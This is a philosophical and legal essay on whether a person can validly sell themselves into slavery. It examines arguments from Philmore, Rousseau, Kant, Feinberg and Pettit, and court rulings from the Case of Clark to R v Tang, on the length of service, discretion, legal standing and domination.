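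The importance of the decisions handed over matters more than their number. Suppose a woman agrees to let her uncle decide whom she marries, and nothing else. That one decision affects where she lives, whether she has children and how she spends most of her evenings. Her agreement seems far worse than the actor's. But people disagree about which decisions are important, and someone who does not care where he lives may care a great deal about what he eats. Each person could judge for themselves, but their judgement may change after they have signed, and then it matters whether they can still withdraw.

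Discretion is how far the other party can decide as he likes. Philosophers call it domination when someone is subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other person uses it. Discretion also affects the other two measures. If a master may decide anything, his power covers whom the servant marries, even if the contract does not mention marriage and the master has never thought about it. So unlimited discretion over someone who cannot leave is worrying even if the master gives only a few trivial orders.

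### Is slavery only a very long job?

Breadth seems to offer liberals an easy way to distinguish a job from slavery, since an employee hands over part of his life and a slave hands over all of it. Philmore (1982), in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, denies that this is a difference of principle. J. Philmore was a pseudonym of David Ellerman, who wrote the article as a spoof on Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who had said that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Ellerman himself thinks that slave contracts and employment contracts are both invalid, for reasons to do with personhood, but the article presents the other consistent position, which is to accept both.

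The argument starts from the way we treat other assets. The owner of a machine may hire it out or sell it, but someone whose only asset is his ability to work may only hire that ability out. Philmore thinks the difference is that hiring out provides some of the services and selling provides all of them, so that renting oneself and selling oneself "differ primarily in their extent and duration". He quotes James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, who likewise says that an employer who pays wages buys labour for a day or a year, while a slave owner buys at once all the labour the man can ever perform. Philmore then asks why it is good judgement to sell one's labour day by day, without knowing whether there will be work tomorrow, but poor judgement to gain security by selling it all at once.

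A difference can be important even if it is only one of extent. A blood donor gives about half a litre, and would die if he gave all five. But Philmore is right that liberals need to explain why selling all of one's labour is different from selling some of it.

Philmore's own proposal is milder than slavery as Mill understood it. He describes a contract to work for one master until a set retirement age, in return for guaranteed food, clothing and housing, or an equivalent income. He calls this "warranteeism", a name he takes from an American defender of slavery. The worker keeps his property and his political rights, and the master has duties to him. Philmore argues that Locke, Montesquieu and the English jurist William Blackstone would not have objected to this, because their objection was to a master's absolute power, including the power to kill. Blackstone even compared a right to someone's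 perpetual service with an apprenticeship, which he saw as the same subjection for seven years.

Philmore also answers Montesquieu and Blackstone's argument that self-sale cannot be a real sale because all the seller's property, including the price, passes to the master. The argument works only if the seller hands over everything, so it fails if the seller keeps a bank account or has the money paid to somebody else, as Feinberg's generous seller does.

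An invented example shows what difference selling all at once makes. Two clerks do the same work for 1,840 hours a year over 45 years, at a rate of $20 an hour, or $36,800 a year. One sells her labour by the hour. The other sells her whole career on the first day for its present value, which is about $902,000 at an interest rate of 3 per cent. On any given day, the employer makes the same decisions for both clerks, and both go home at the same time. If breadth is measured at a single moment, as it was earlier, they have handed over the same amount.

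The two clerks soon differ in how much discretion they have given their employers. The hourly clerk's employer only has to describe the work he wants done now, and if he asks for something she never expected to do, she can leave. The other employer has to settle today what his clerk will be doing in forty years, which nobody can do well because the business may have changed beyond recognition by then. The contract must either keep her at today's tasks for ever or let the employer decide later, and an employer who has paid $902,000 will want to decide later. Kant's requirement that the work be determinate is easy to meet for a day and very hard to meet for a career, unless the service is as narrow as playing the organ on Sundays. Selling labour for a long time therefore tends to make the contract broader, even if the clerk's working day stays the same.

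The same point answers Philmore's economic argument for allowing lifetime sales of labour. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a competitive economy reaches a result in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. They assumed that people can trade every good and service, including their future labour, so Philmore argues that a law against lifetime sales would undermine the theorem. But in their model, people trade particular services at particular dates and in particular circumstances. Someone who sold a lifetime of labour would be agreeing to a very long list of specified tasks. The buyer would not acquire any right to tell her what to do next, so the theorem does not support selling obedience.

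Philmore's next reply is that the clerk who sold her career could leave after all. Courts usually make people who break a contract pay damages rather than force them to perform it, so she could walk out if she returned a proportionate part of the price. If she left after ten years, she would owe 35/45 of $902,000, or about $702,000. If she had already spent the money on her mother's medical treatment, she could offer to pay in instalments over the remaining 35 years. At 3 per cent interest, this would cost her about $32,700 a year out of a wage of $36,800.

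She would be better off than the labourers in Mill's letter, because she could choose whom to work for. But she would have about $4,100 a year to live on and would work mostly for the benefit of the person who bought her career. A bankruptcy court might cancel the debt, but buyers who expected that would not pay $902,000.

Liberals can therefore answer Philmore with a principle that does not depend simply on counting hours. A person may let someone else direct her if the other's discretion has limits that she can understand when she agrees, or if she can end the arrangement at will. An ordinary job usually meets both conditions, and slavery meets neither.

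### Monks and soldiers

Monks and soldiers are test cases for this principle because they submit to others in almost everything, and most liberals accept both arrangements. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict says that monks should not have even their own bodies and wills at their disposal. They own nothing, and the abbot decides what work they do and when. If breadth alone made an arrangement wrong, monastic life would be wrong from the first day.

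Several things make a monk's vow of obedience acceptable. The Rule gives a newcomer a year's trial, in which he hears all of it read out three times and may leave whenever he likes, so he has some of the experience that Mill thought people lacked when they signed for life. The abbot has to keep the Rule too, and a monk who thinks a task is impossible may explain why. Above all, a modern state will not bring back a monk who leaves. In medieval England, the Crown could order a runaway monk arrested and returned to his superior. The vow was as broad then as it is now, but enforcement made it much closer to selling oneself.

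Even without enforcement, breadth can make it hard to leave. After thirty years, a monk may have no savings, no home and few friends outside the monastery. Catholic church law gives him no claim to be paid for his work if he goes, although it requires the order to treat him with fairness and charity. If he changes his mind, he will lack many of the things he needs to leave, unlike someone who handed over only his Sundays.

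Soldiers are harder to account for. The army decides where they live, what they wear and when they sleep, and it may order them to risk their lives, which is as important a decision as anyone can hand over. In many countries even volunteers cannot resign during their term, and desertion is a crime. On the principle just stated, the case then depends on whether the limits to the army's discretion are clear enough, but a recruit can hardly predict what a war will require.

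Liberals who accept military service usually appeal to its purpose. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that society may compel people to bear a fair share of the common defence. But suppose a private security company recruited people for five years on exactly the army's terms, and asked the police to return anyone who left. Most of us would regard this as a kind of indenture, although the recruits would have given up no more than soldiers do, and for no longer. So accepting armies doesn't commit us to thinking that breadth is harmless, because we accept them as an exception for a public need, and only for as long as the need lasts.

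The purpose also limits what officers may order. A general who sends recruits to build his holiday house is abusing his rank, even if the work is easier than a day's training. The recruits have handed over nearly every decision about their daily lives, but not for his private use. This limit protects them only if they can complain to someone who has to listen.

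## Legal standing: ceasing to be someone who can make claims

A soldier whose general sends him to build a holiday house can complain to someone who has to hear him, but a slave cannot. Roman officials turned some free people into slaves just by refusing to hear their claims to be free. Ellerman, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, quotes the *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian, under which a free person over twenty became a slave if he let someone sell him in order to share the price. The rule dealt with a fraud in which the man took his share and then went to court to prove that he had been free all along. The officials refused to hear the case, and a person who cannot get a judge to hear that he is free is, for practical purposes, a slave.

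Losing legal standing makes every other term of a self-enslavement contract unreliable. Suppose the buyer promises good food, a free day each week, and never to sell the slave away from his wife. A worker could sue an employer who broke his promises, but a slave can only remind his master of them and hope he keeps them. Some philosophers have concluded that such an agreement is not a contract.

### Rousseau and Kant on the slave as a contracting party

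Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued this in *The Social Contract* (1762), partly against the German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf. *Translatio versus Concessio* (Ellerman 2005) quotes Rousseau's summary of Pufendorf's view that we can transfer our liberty to others by contract, just as we transfer our property. Rousseau replies that the seller can get nothing in return, because whatever a slave has belongs to his master. If the slave had a right against the master, the master would own that right too, and it makes no sense for the master to have a right against himself. So the slave owes everything and the master owes nothing, and Rousseau thinks this is enough to make the agreement void.

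Philmore answered a similar argument about the price by pointing out that the buyer could pay somebody else. In *Voluntary Slavery*, Danny Frederick adds that the buyer has to do everything he agreed to do before the slavery begins, and the seller has to spend the money or give it away by then, because afterwards the master could order him to hand it back. If they do it in this order, the exchange is real, and a father who sells himself to pay for his daughter's operation can get what he bargained for.

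But the price cannot include anything the master is supposed to do later. This matters because the usual economic argument for allowing self-sale is that it would give poor workers security. The economist Frank Knight, whom Ellerman quotes, wrote that labourers who could make enforceable long-term contracts would be more secure, in the sense that a slave is secure. That security consists of food, housing and care over the coming decades, and a worker can rely on these only if he keeps the legal standing to sue when they stop.

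In the *Doctrine of Right*, Immanuel Kant argues that a contract by which someone gives up his whole freedom for another's benefit contradicts itself. The seller would cease to be a person, so he would have no duty to keep the contract, and the master could hold him only by force. Later in the book, Kant adds that only a person can make a contract, so nobody can use one to stop being a person.

A difficulty arises if the slave runs away and his master accuses him of breaking his word. If the slave has a duty to come back, he can still owe things to others, and the contract has not made him mere property. If he has no such duty, the master may chase him as he would chase a runaway horse, but has no grounds for the accusation.

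I don't think this shows that the contract is impossible, though. The seller is a person when he signs. Once he has delivered himself, the buyer relies on ownership rather than on the seller's word, just as someone who buys a horse doesn't need a promise from the horse. Some ordinary contracts also remove one of the parties when they are carried out. For example, a patient can make a valid agreement to pay a Swiss clinic to help him die.

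Kant himself thinks a person can lose legal standing. He allows a court to make a criminal another person's tool, whom the owner may then sell. In a 1793 essay that Ellerman quotes, he says people can lose their legal standing through their own crime but never by contract. He explains the difference by claiming that a human being can be his own master but does not own himself, so he has no title to sell. People who think we own ourselves, as Robert Nozick did, will reject that claim, and pointing out a contradiction in the contract will not persuade them.

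American lawmakers found no logical obstacle to selling oneself into slavery either. According to Ellerman, at least six states passed laws in the decade before the Civil War that let free Black people become slaves voluntarily. Louisiana's law of 1859 allowed them to choose a master and serve him for life. Many free Black people in the South were facing expulsion or harsh new restrictions, so their signatures would have been weak evidence of what they wanted. But the courts could carry out the arrangement, which means the objection to it has to be moral.

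### Handing over responsibility

Ellerman's own version of the argument begins with a fact about people, that they cannot hand over their judgement, rather than with the logic of contracts. He traces the idea to Martin Luther, who said nobody can believe on another person's behalf. Spinoza extended this to judgement in general, which he thought a person "cannot abdicate even with consent". The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson turned it into a test, by which a right is alienable, meaning that its owner can transfer it, only if the transfer can actually take effect. I can transfer my coat by giving it to you, but if I promise to believe whatever you tell me, I still have to decide to go along with you each time.

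Ellerman thinks the same is true of responsibility for what we do. A man paid to burn down a warehouse cannot excuse himself by saying he was only his employer's instrument, because both of them took part and both are guilty. A slave is in the same position, because all he can do to fulfil the contract is obey, and obeying is something a responsible person does. Rousseau had argued in his *Discourse on Inequality* that it does not matter to me what a buyer does with goods I have sold him, but if I sell him my freedom, he may use me to commit crimes, and I will share the guilt.

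On Ellerman's view, nobody can carry out an agreement to become a thing, and a legal system that recognizes such an agreement pretends otherwise. He calls this a mismatch between the person's legal status and the facts. The mismatch makes the contract void however freely the person consented, so he does not need to claim that people who sell themselves are confused or desperate.

American slave law provides good evidence that the denial of slaves' personhood was a pretence. One judge wrote that slaves were rational beings who could commit crimes, and that the law regarded them as persons in this respect, but for civil purposes "they are things, not persons". The abolitionist William Goodell observed that the slave is a chattel on all other occasions but becomes a person "whenever he is to be punished".

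Ellerman finds the same mismatch in coverture, the old English marriage rule that Blackstone said suspended "the very being or legal existence of the woman". An unmarried woman could own property and manage her own affairs, but she lost these powers when she married. In 1825 the reformer William Thompson asked what mysterious circumstance in marriage could change a rational adult so completely. Ellerman infers that legislatures abolished coverture because wives remained as competent as before, not because anyone doubted that brides had agreed to marry.

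This argument depends on the transfer being impossible, but Ellerman discusses an imaginary case in which it is possible. Suppose an employer could operate a worker's body through a computer implanted in her brain. While the implant was on, she would have no influence over what her body did and would not be responsible for it, so the contract would match the facts. If the only objection to slavery were that the contract misdescribes the facts, a lifetime contract for the implant would be more acceptable than ordinary slavery. Yet it seems considerably worse, like the surgery that makes a patient permanently obedient. Ellerman says that the implant temporarily robs the worker of her personhood. This suggests that his deeper objection is to the loss itself, which would have to be wrong whether or not the legal documents described it truthfully.

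### Duties without rights

Frederick thinks the "mere thing" argument starts from a mistake, which he attributes to Rousseau and Ellerman, among others. He argues that slavery is a relation between persons. Nobody can literally enslave a cat or a chair, so if a slave had to be a thing, there could never have been any slaves. Calling a slave a thing is a metaphor. *Voluntary Slavery* notes that every society that practised slavery held slaves responsible for their actions and punished them for crimes. On Frederick's account, a slave also keeps his duties to everybody else. If his master orders him to rob a neighbour, the order has no legal force, and the slave has a duty to disobey it.

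Frederick is right that this arrangement is possible, since a person can agree to obey, as his slave has. But his description shows what Goodell was complaining about. The slave has a legal duty to do whatever the master says, cannot release himself from it, and has no rights against the master. He keeps the part of legal personality that lets others blame and punish him, but loses the part that would let him complain. A legislature could write these rules without contradicting itself, so the standing objection should be that they are one-sided.

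Frederick then defends some slave contracts. He thinks people can discover what kind of life will fulfil them only by trying it, and that for some people this might be a life of complete obedience. One example is a weak-willed person who longs to serve but knows he would quit when the work got hard. If he could leave whenever he liked, Frederick says, he would only be play-acting. But Frederick rejects lifelong contracts, much as Mill does, because nobody can be certain that a life that suits him now will suit him in twenty years. He would have courts enforce fixed terms of up to about five years, which the slave could renew.

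Frederick also wants to stop murderers from using the contract as a licence to kill, so he adds a duty not to kill the slave. Since the master cannot owe the slave anything, Frederick has to put this duty in the criminal law. The slave is then protected as animals are under cruelty laws, where officials may prosecute an owner but the animal has no claim of its own. Ellerman imagines a man who agrees to live as his neighbour's dog in return for several walks a day and a nice piece of meat for dinner. If the neighbour got tired of him and had him put down, we would call it murder. Frederick's rule correctly treats the killing as a crime, but the man might want to complain about many things short of killing. Even in five years, a master with no duties to his slave could ruin the slave's health.

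### Waiving a right and giving it up

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, distinguishes waiving the exercise of a right, which leaves the right in place, from relinquishing the right itself. This distinction helps to explain how standing and the power to withdraw are connected. Someone who gives away all his goods and lives by begging still has the right to own property, because he can start acquiring things again tomorrow. If the state let him formally renounce that right, he could use objects and occupy places but never own them. Feinberg compares someone who had done this to a monk whose vow of poverty the state enforces.

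Feinberg's example for liberty is a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key. He has arranged for people to bring his food and take out his rubbish every morning at nine, until further notice. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait another twenty-three hours before he can tell anyone. During those hours he is worse off than most slaves, who can at least walk about. But he still has his right to liberty, and when the delivery men arrive he can claim his liberty back. Feinberg contrasts him with a man who has sold himself for good and can come and go only as his master allows, however often he changes his mind.

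The man in the locked room has kept the power to withdraw. When he says "I want to leave", other people have a duty to stop confining him, and he can call on the state if they refuse. A slave can say the same words, but they don't have this effect. The power to withdraw is insecure without legal standing, because a person without standing cannot call on the state to enforce it.

Feinberg complicates the distinction by describing two ways of waiving a right. In the more familiar way, a person can change his mind at any point, as with a living will. In the stronger way, he gives up the right for a fixed period and cannot have it back until the period ends. Feinberg imagines, as an example, an annual spring rite in which men with knives and bows enter a forest and, for one hour, each may kill any of the others. Frederick's five-year slave has likewise waived his liberty in the stronger way.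 Feinberg thinks a waiver of this kind differs only in degree from giving the right up for good.

The spring rite suggests that the length of an arrangement is a poor guide to its danger. The rite lasts only an hour, so hardly any participant would spend long regretting his choice, but some would be dead at the end of it. When people cannot object to what others do to them, what the others may do matters at least as much as how long the arrangement lasts. Feinberg thinks the state could ban the rite because the deaths would harm the public and leave many dependants behind, and because men who joined to avoid disgrace would not clearly be choosing it. He does not base the ban on the claim that our lives are not ours to risk.

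Feinberg reads the American founders' idea of inalienable rights the same way. A person may decide to stop exercising his right to liberty or life, but he may not give up the right to decide. Feinberg also takes seriously a more radical view, close to the one in *Harm to Self*, that a person could renounce even that right if his choice were fully voluntary. The founders' position explains why liberals can respect someone's choice to obey another person today without letting that choice settle what he must do in ten years. It also makes permanence part of the objection to slavery, since the seller loses the chance to decide again.

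### Living under a kind master

R. M. Hare described slavery as a status in society combined with a relation to a master, and he thought neither was wrong in itself. In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), he imagines an island called Juba whose slaves live comfortably and suffer no cruel punishments. Free but very poor people from the neighbouring island of Camaica regularly try to become slaves there. Hare, a utilitarian, thought slavery was wrong because in practice it generally makes people miserable. Given human nature, he thought, masters with that much power would be unlikely to keep using it humanely.

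Hare's two parts can vary separately, since a legal system might give slaves some rights and still leave them under a master. In the second century, the Roman emperor Antoninus Pius ordered that if a slave fled to a temple or a statue of the emperor and the governor found that the slave's master had been intolerably cruel, the master had to sell him. The slave could have an official consider his complaint, but even if he succeeded, he would still have a master.

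Philosophical republicans think that Hare's slaves on Juba are wronged even if their masters never become cruel. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Romans, for whom the slave was the clearest example of an unfree person, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". On this view the wrong is domination. Someone who dominates another person can remove one of that person's options, replace it with a worse one, lie about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these things. Pettit's example is an employee who can speak freely at election time only because his boss, who could fire him for his political opinions, permits it.

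Domination in a single choice may be minor. Pettit thinks it becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. People have enough security in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Slaves on Juba could not pass this test, because even a slave who is doing well has reason to keep his master pleased.

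Pettit contrasts his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who thinks the main wrong is inferiority to another person. According to Pettit, inferiority in Kolodny's sense requires that the people involved register the difference in power, so a master might end it by refusing to use or endorse his position. A man might inherit a slave, be ashamed of it and never give him an order, but not free him. Even if this ended the inferiority, the slave would still be in danger, because when the man dies or goes bankrupt, somebody who is not ashamed may acquire the slave. This counts in favour of Pettit's account, which does not depend on what the current master thinks of his power.

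Frank Lovett believes that Mill needed an account of this kind. In his essay on consensual domination, he argues that the negative conception of liberty was still fairly new when Mill adopted it from Bentham's circle, and that it had obscured an older idea of freedom as independence from arbitrary power. Under the older idea, a man who sells himself is "no longer free" from the moment of the sale, however indulgent his master is.

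*Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (Beaumont 2019) defends Mill against the charge that he ignored domination. In *On Liberty*, Mill writes approvingly of patriots who wanted to limit rulers' power over the community, not merely to stop them abusing it. According to Beaumont, even Pettit, who had once made the charge, later accepted that *The Subjection of Women* is about wives who lose their freedom to husbands who might never interfere. Mill complains in that book that no man has to prove, before he marries, that he is fit to hold absolute power. Beaumont is right that Mill understood domination, even if the formula behind Mill's paragraph on slavery leaves it out.

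Whether domination is a matter of legal standing or of being able to leave depends on what would check the other person's power. Pettit mostly emphasizes law, which gives people protection and recourse, though he allows that social norms may sometimes be enough. His outspoken employee would be more secure if he could sue for unfair dismissal. He would also be more secure if there were an equally good job across the street, because the threat of dismissal would not frighten him much. Both would make his boss's power less arbitrary, but they work differently. A court can act only on wrongs the law already defines, such as assault or unpaid wages. Leaving works against every kind of bad treatment, including kinds the law does not define, but it does not remedy a beating that has already happened, and it helps only people who are able to leave.

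So domination is a matter of both, and therefore partly a matter of breadth, since someone with power over very little can't do much harm with it. The idea applies well beyond slavery. In *Liberal Freedom*, a review of Eric MacGilvray's book of the same title, Lovett describes the republican ideal as a society of equal citizens with "no one the master of any other". He adds that if this is what freedom means, we should also examine wage labour and patriarchal families closely.

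### A servant for life who can go to court

If loss of standing were the whole objection, the contract should become acceptable once we give the seller his standing back. Ellerman quotes Pufendorf's account of an arrangement rather like this, in which a servant voluntarily offers himself for perpetual service. The servant owes constant labour in whatever the master commands and hands over everything he earns, and the master owes him lifelong maintenance. John Locke accepted something similar. He noted that people in the Old Testament sold themselves, but said this was "only to Drudgery, not to Slavery", because the master's power over them had limits.

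Suppose a modern court will hear Pufendorf's servant on the same terms as anyone else. If his master stops feeding him, hits him or steals his letters, he can sue and win. This is a great improvement on slavery. It also makes the arrangement a little narrower, since a master who has to pay damages for hitting his servant no longer has the right to hit him.

Now suppose that the master orders him to move to another country, to work nights for the next ten years, and not to marry. The servant goes to court, but the contract requires him to obey all lawful commands, and these are lawful. If he refuses, the master can ask the same court to make him obey. The servant has standing, but nearly every claim he could bring fails because he signed away the rights it would depend on. Hardly anyone who objects to self-enslavement would be satisfied with this. So a contract can be wrong for much the same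 reasons as slavery even if the servant can still be heard in court.

A defender of the standing account could reply that the servant's standing is too thin, and that he should also be able to ask the court to release him for a good reason. The court would then resemble the impartial authority that Mill wanted for permanent engagements. Locke noted an ancient precedent in Exodus, where a master who knocked out his servant's eye or tooth had to let him go free. Adding more reasons for release, such as cruelty, illness or an unreasonable order to emigrate, improves the servant's position by giving him more ways to get out. If his own wish to leave counted as a sufficient reason, he would have the power to withdraw, and the court would only have to make sure that his master let him go.

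## What the law forbids: length of service, forced performance and ownership

Pufendorf's servant for life can sue his master but cannot leave him. In most countries today, he could give notice. Legislators and judges have often had to decide which agreements to serve another person to uphold, and their decisions are evidence of which feature of the slave contract people find hardest to accept.

This evidence needs careful handling, because lawmakers and judges act for convenience as well as on principle. A judge may refuse to order a cook back to her kitchen because it is wrong to force her, or because no court can supervise her cooking. Legal systems also copy one another. Austrian estate employees have had a right to leave since 1923, but the wording in JUSLINE's *§ 18 GAngG* is nearly identical to an older section of the German Civil Code, so the two countries hardly count as independent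 evidence. The law has also changed over time. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024), a historical article, describes a fourteenth-century body of Scots law under which a free man could give up his liberty in court and never recover it in his lifetime. We can therefore learn more from lawmakers' reasons and exceptions than from the bare fact that they forbade something.

### Limits on the length of service

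Article 1780 of the French Civil Code of 1804, one of the best-known limits, allows a person to engage his services only for a limited time or for a definite undertaking ("à temps, ou pour une entreprise déterminée"). It was drafted fifteen years after the Revolution abolished what remained of serfdom. The article is still in force, and French Business Law, a law firm's website, prints it as part of the present code.

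Limits on time and limits on the task both ensure that the service ends, since a definite undertaking, such as building a house, is over when the house is finished. The rule is therefore not partly about breadth, as the word "or" might suggest. The article does not restrict what the servant gives up in the meantime. It would allow a valet to promise that for two years he would do anything his master asked, but it would not allow a man to promise to play the organ every Sunday until he died.

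Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2024), which sets out the successive versions of the article, shows that legislators added to it in 1890. The addition let either party end a service contract of no fixed length at any time, though the other might be entitled to damages, and nobody could waive the right to damages in advance. Since 2016, article 1210 has prohibited perpetual commitments of every kind, including supply contracts between companies. A contract to deliver gravel does not threaten anyone's personal freedom, so the French objection to permanent contracts must rest partly on the economic inconvenience of tying up people's affairs for ever.

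Section 624 of the German Civil Code, as printed in *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (1956), instead lets someone who has agreed to serve for their own or another person's lifetime, or for more than five years, give six months' notice once five years have passed. The contract is valid, and only the worker can end it this way. An employer can therefore guarantee a housekeeper a job for life without her having to stay for life. This gives her some of the security that Frank Knight thought workers could get by binding themselves, although an employer who may lose her after five and a half years will probably offer less for her promise.

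California's limit is longer, at seven years. Mondaq's *Seven Years Hard Labor [Code]* quotes the original rule of 1872, under which nobody could enforce a contract of personal service against an employee for more than two years. Legislators amended it in 1901, 1919 and 1931, according to Legislative Intent Service's *Labor Code Section 2855* (2023). If the employee voluntarily stays past the limit, the old contract serves only as evidence of what the pay should be. In 1944 the actress Olivia de Havilland relied on the limit against Warner Bros., which had suspended her several times for refusing roles and added the lost weeks to her term. A California appeal court held that the limit meant seven calendar years.

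Recording artists get less protection. Under the current text of *Labor Code section 2855* on Public.law, a singer who wants to leave after seven years must give written notice, and the company can claim damages for every record she owed but did not deliver. If her contract was for seven albums and she has made four, she is free to stop singing for the company but may face a claim for the other three. There is no obvious principle that would protect film actors more than singers, and the more likely explanation is that record companies lobbied for the exception and film studios did not get one.

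No principle explains why an employer may hold someone to a seventh year but not an eighth. Legislators who want to prevent very long commitments have to choose a number, and they choose different ones. The French, German and California rules all limit how long a person can be bound, without limiting the range of the work.

Other laws limit breadth, especially those on working hours. In Britain the Working Time Regulations 1998 limit the average working week to 48 hours. A worker can agree to work more, but he must be able to cancel that agreement later, and his employer cannot require more than three months' notice.

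### Why courts do not force people to work

These limits don't settle what happens if someone wants to leave before the seven years are up. The Indiana Supreme Court addressed this question in the *Case of Clark* in 1821. According to Lighty's *Mary Clark Research Summary*, Mary Clark was born into slavery in Kentucky. A purchaser brought her to Vincennes, Indiana, in 1815, and in October 1816 she signed an indenture binding her to serve G. W. Johnston as a house maid for 20 years. She later applied for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires anyone holding a person to bring them before a judge and justify holding them. Johnston produced the indenture, the county court sent her back with him, and she appealed.

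The judges assumed that Clark had signed as a free woman and of her own accord, which favored Johnston. The Indianapolis Recorder newspaper reports that Black workers had to sign indentures they could not read and risked being sent back to slavery in the South if they refused. Such indentures lasted between 10 and 99 years, according to IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis. But because the judges assumed consent, the case directly tests whether consent at the start can settle what happens later.

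Judge Holman began with Clark's request to leave, which showed that she was now serving against her will. Indiana's constitution prohibited involuntary servitude. Johnston could win only if her signature five years earlier made her service voluntary in law, whatever she wanted now. Holman said it could not, because courts do not order people to carry out contracts of personal service. They may order someone to hand over land he has sold, since that has nothing to do with his person. But a servant would have to work for years under someone she had just fought in court, who would have "a continual right of command" over her. Holman thought this would be as degrading as absolute slavery.

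Johnston replied, in effect, that he was not asking for an order, only that the court not interfere while he kept her. Holman thought this was worse, because every creditor could then seize his debtor and exercise "the law of the strong". So refusing to enforce the contract, as Mill recommended, protects the seller only if a court will also order her release.

Holman applied his reasoning to anyone who contracts to work for "a day, a month, a year, or a series of years", so in his view the indenture's length did not make it objectionable. The breadth of a servant's work matters more to him, because a master who is always entitled to give orders humiliates the servant in a way that a buyer of land does not humiliate the seller. Clark still had legal standing, since she was able to bring the case. She complained that she could not leave, and the court accepted her complaint.

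Some of Holman's argument is about convenience, such as his worry that the parties would irritate each other, but his exceptions are more revealing. He allowed masters to hold apprentices to their articles, reasoning that apprentices were minors whose parents had transferred their authority to the master. He also excepted soldiers and sailors on grounds of national policy. He did not suggest that any adult could create a similar exception for himself by contract.

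The ruling did not end bondage in Indiana. Lighty notes that the census recorded slaves there until 1840. Employers elsewhere found that they did not need a court order to make a worker return if the state would punish him for leaving. Colonial indenture relied on such punishment, as *The Agreement and the Girmitiya* showed for Mauritius, and so did Alabama's farm labour law at the start of the twentieth century.

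Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, signed a contract in December 1907 to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which it planned to deduct from his wages at $1.25 a month. He left in early February without repaying the money. Alabama punished workers who took an advance intending to cheat their employer, but intent was difficult to prove, so legislators had changed the statute to make the failure to work or repay sufficient evidence of it. The state's courts also barred defendants from testifying about intentions they had not told anyone about, so Bailey could not tell the jury that he had meant to keep his promise. The jury found him guilty, and the judge sentenced him to a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay.

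The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), by seven votes to two according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama*. Justice Charles Evans Hughes relied on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for crime, and on an 1867 act against peonage, which is compulsory service to pay off a debt. Everyone agreed that Alabama could not let the company lock Bailey up until he had worked off $15, or send constables to bring him back. Hughes thought threatening him with prison had the same effect. Although Bailey had agreed to do the work, the contract made him liable for the company's loss "but not to enforced labor".

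Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He thought the threat of a fine or imprisonment only added to the motive that the threat of damages already gives a person to keep his promise. "If the contract is one that ought not to be made, prohibit it", he wrote, but if it is fair the state may as well support it. He added that prison labour is not labour for a private master.

Holmes is right that damages put pressure on people too. A singer who faces a claim for three albums may well decide to record them. But Bailey could have raised his $15, about five weeks' wages, in any way he liked, just as a borrower with a mortgage can. A man who has already spent the advance can obey a rule against leaving only by staying with the employer. Holmes also suggests that the state should either prohibit a labour contract or enforce it fully. This overlooks the ordinary position, in which people are free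 to make such contracts and courts award money when someone breaks them.

Even a debt can be used to hold people, however. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914) the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alabama practice in which an employer paid a convict's fine and the convict worked off the cost. Ed Rivers, who had committed a petty theft, agreed to work for nearly ten months. When he left after a few weeks, a court convicted him of breaking the agreement, and a second employer paid the new costs in return for more than fourteen months' work. Each term was short and fixed, but the system could have renewed them indefinitely. The Court held that this was peonage. It quoted an earlier ruling that voluntary peonage differs from the involuntary kind only in "the mode of origin".

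Employers who cannot compel work usually keep a claim for damages, although it may be worth little. Bouchie (2023) points out in *An Indiana Case Defined What Is a ‘Right’* that Johnston had paid Clark only a nominal sum and so was not interested in getting his money back. Courts may also stop someone from working for a competitor. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English judge forbade the opera singer Johanna Wagner to perform at a rival theatre during her engagement but did not order her to sing at Lumley's. Section 236 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 now bars British courts from compelling an employee to work, whether by ordering performance of the contract or by restraining its breach.

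### Ownership without a title

Employment law mostly protects people's power to withdraw, but international law defines slavery in terms of ownership. Article 1 of the 1926 Geneva convention, reprinted in the United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". According to a later United Nations note on the treaty, the 1956 convention on practices similar to slavery and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court use substantially the same definition.

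The definition does not mention length of service or whether the person agreed. It does not require legal title, which no country now grants. Because condition is a matter of fact, while status is a matter of law, a person can be in the condition of a slave in a country where nobody has the legal status of one.

The High Court of Australia relied on this distinction in *R v Tang* (2008). Wei Tang ran a licensed brothel in Melbourne, where five women from Thailand worked. They had agreed to come to Australia and do sex work, and each had to pay off a "debt" of more than A$40,000 by seeing about 900 customers. They worked six days a week, and the brothel kept their passports. Two paid off the debt within months and chose to keep working there for money. The court restored Tang's convictions, rejecting her lawyers' argument that there could be no slavery where ownership of a person was legally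 impossible. The judges thought it significant that Tang and her partners had treated the women as things they had bought, and could use their labour almost without restriction.

The international court that tried crimes from the wars in Yugoslavia had reached a similar view in *Kunarac* (2002), a case about soldiers who held women and girls in houses in the Bosnian town of Foča. One soldier sold two of the girls for 500 Deutschmarks each. The appeal judges held that the prosecution did not need to prove a minimum duration, because enslavement depended on the quality of the relationship between captor and captive. They also held that lack of consent was not an element of the crime, although it could be relevant as evidence. They listed signs of ownership that included control over a person's movements, measures to prevent escape, a claim to exclusive use and forced labour.

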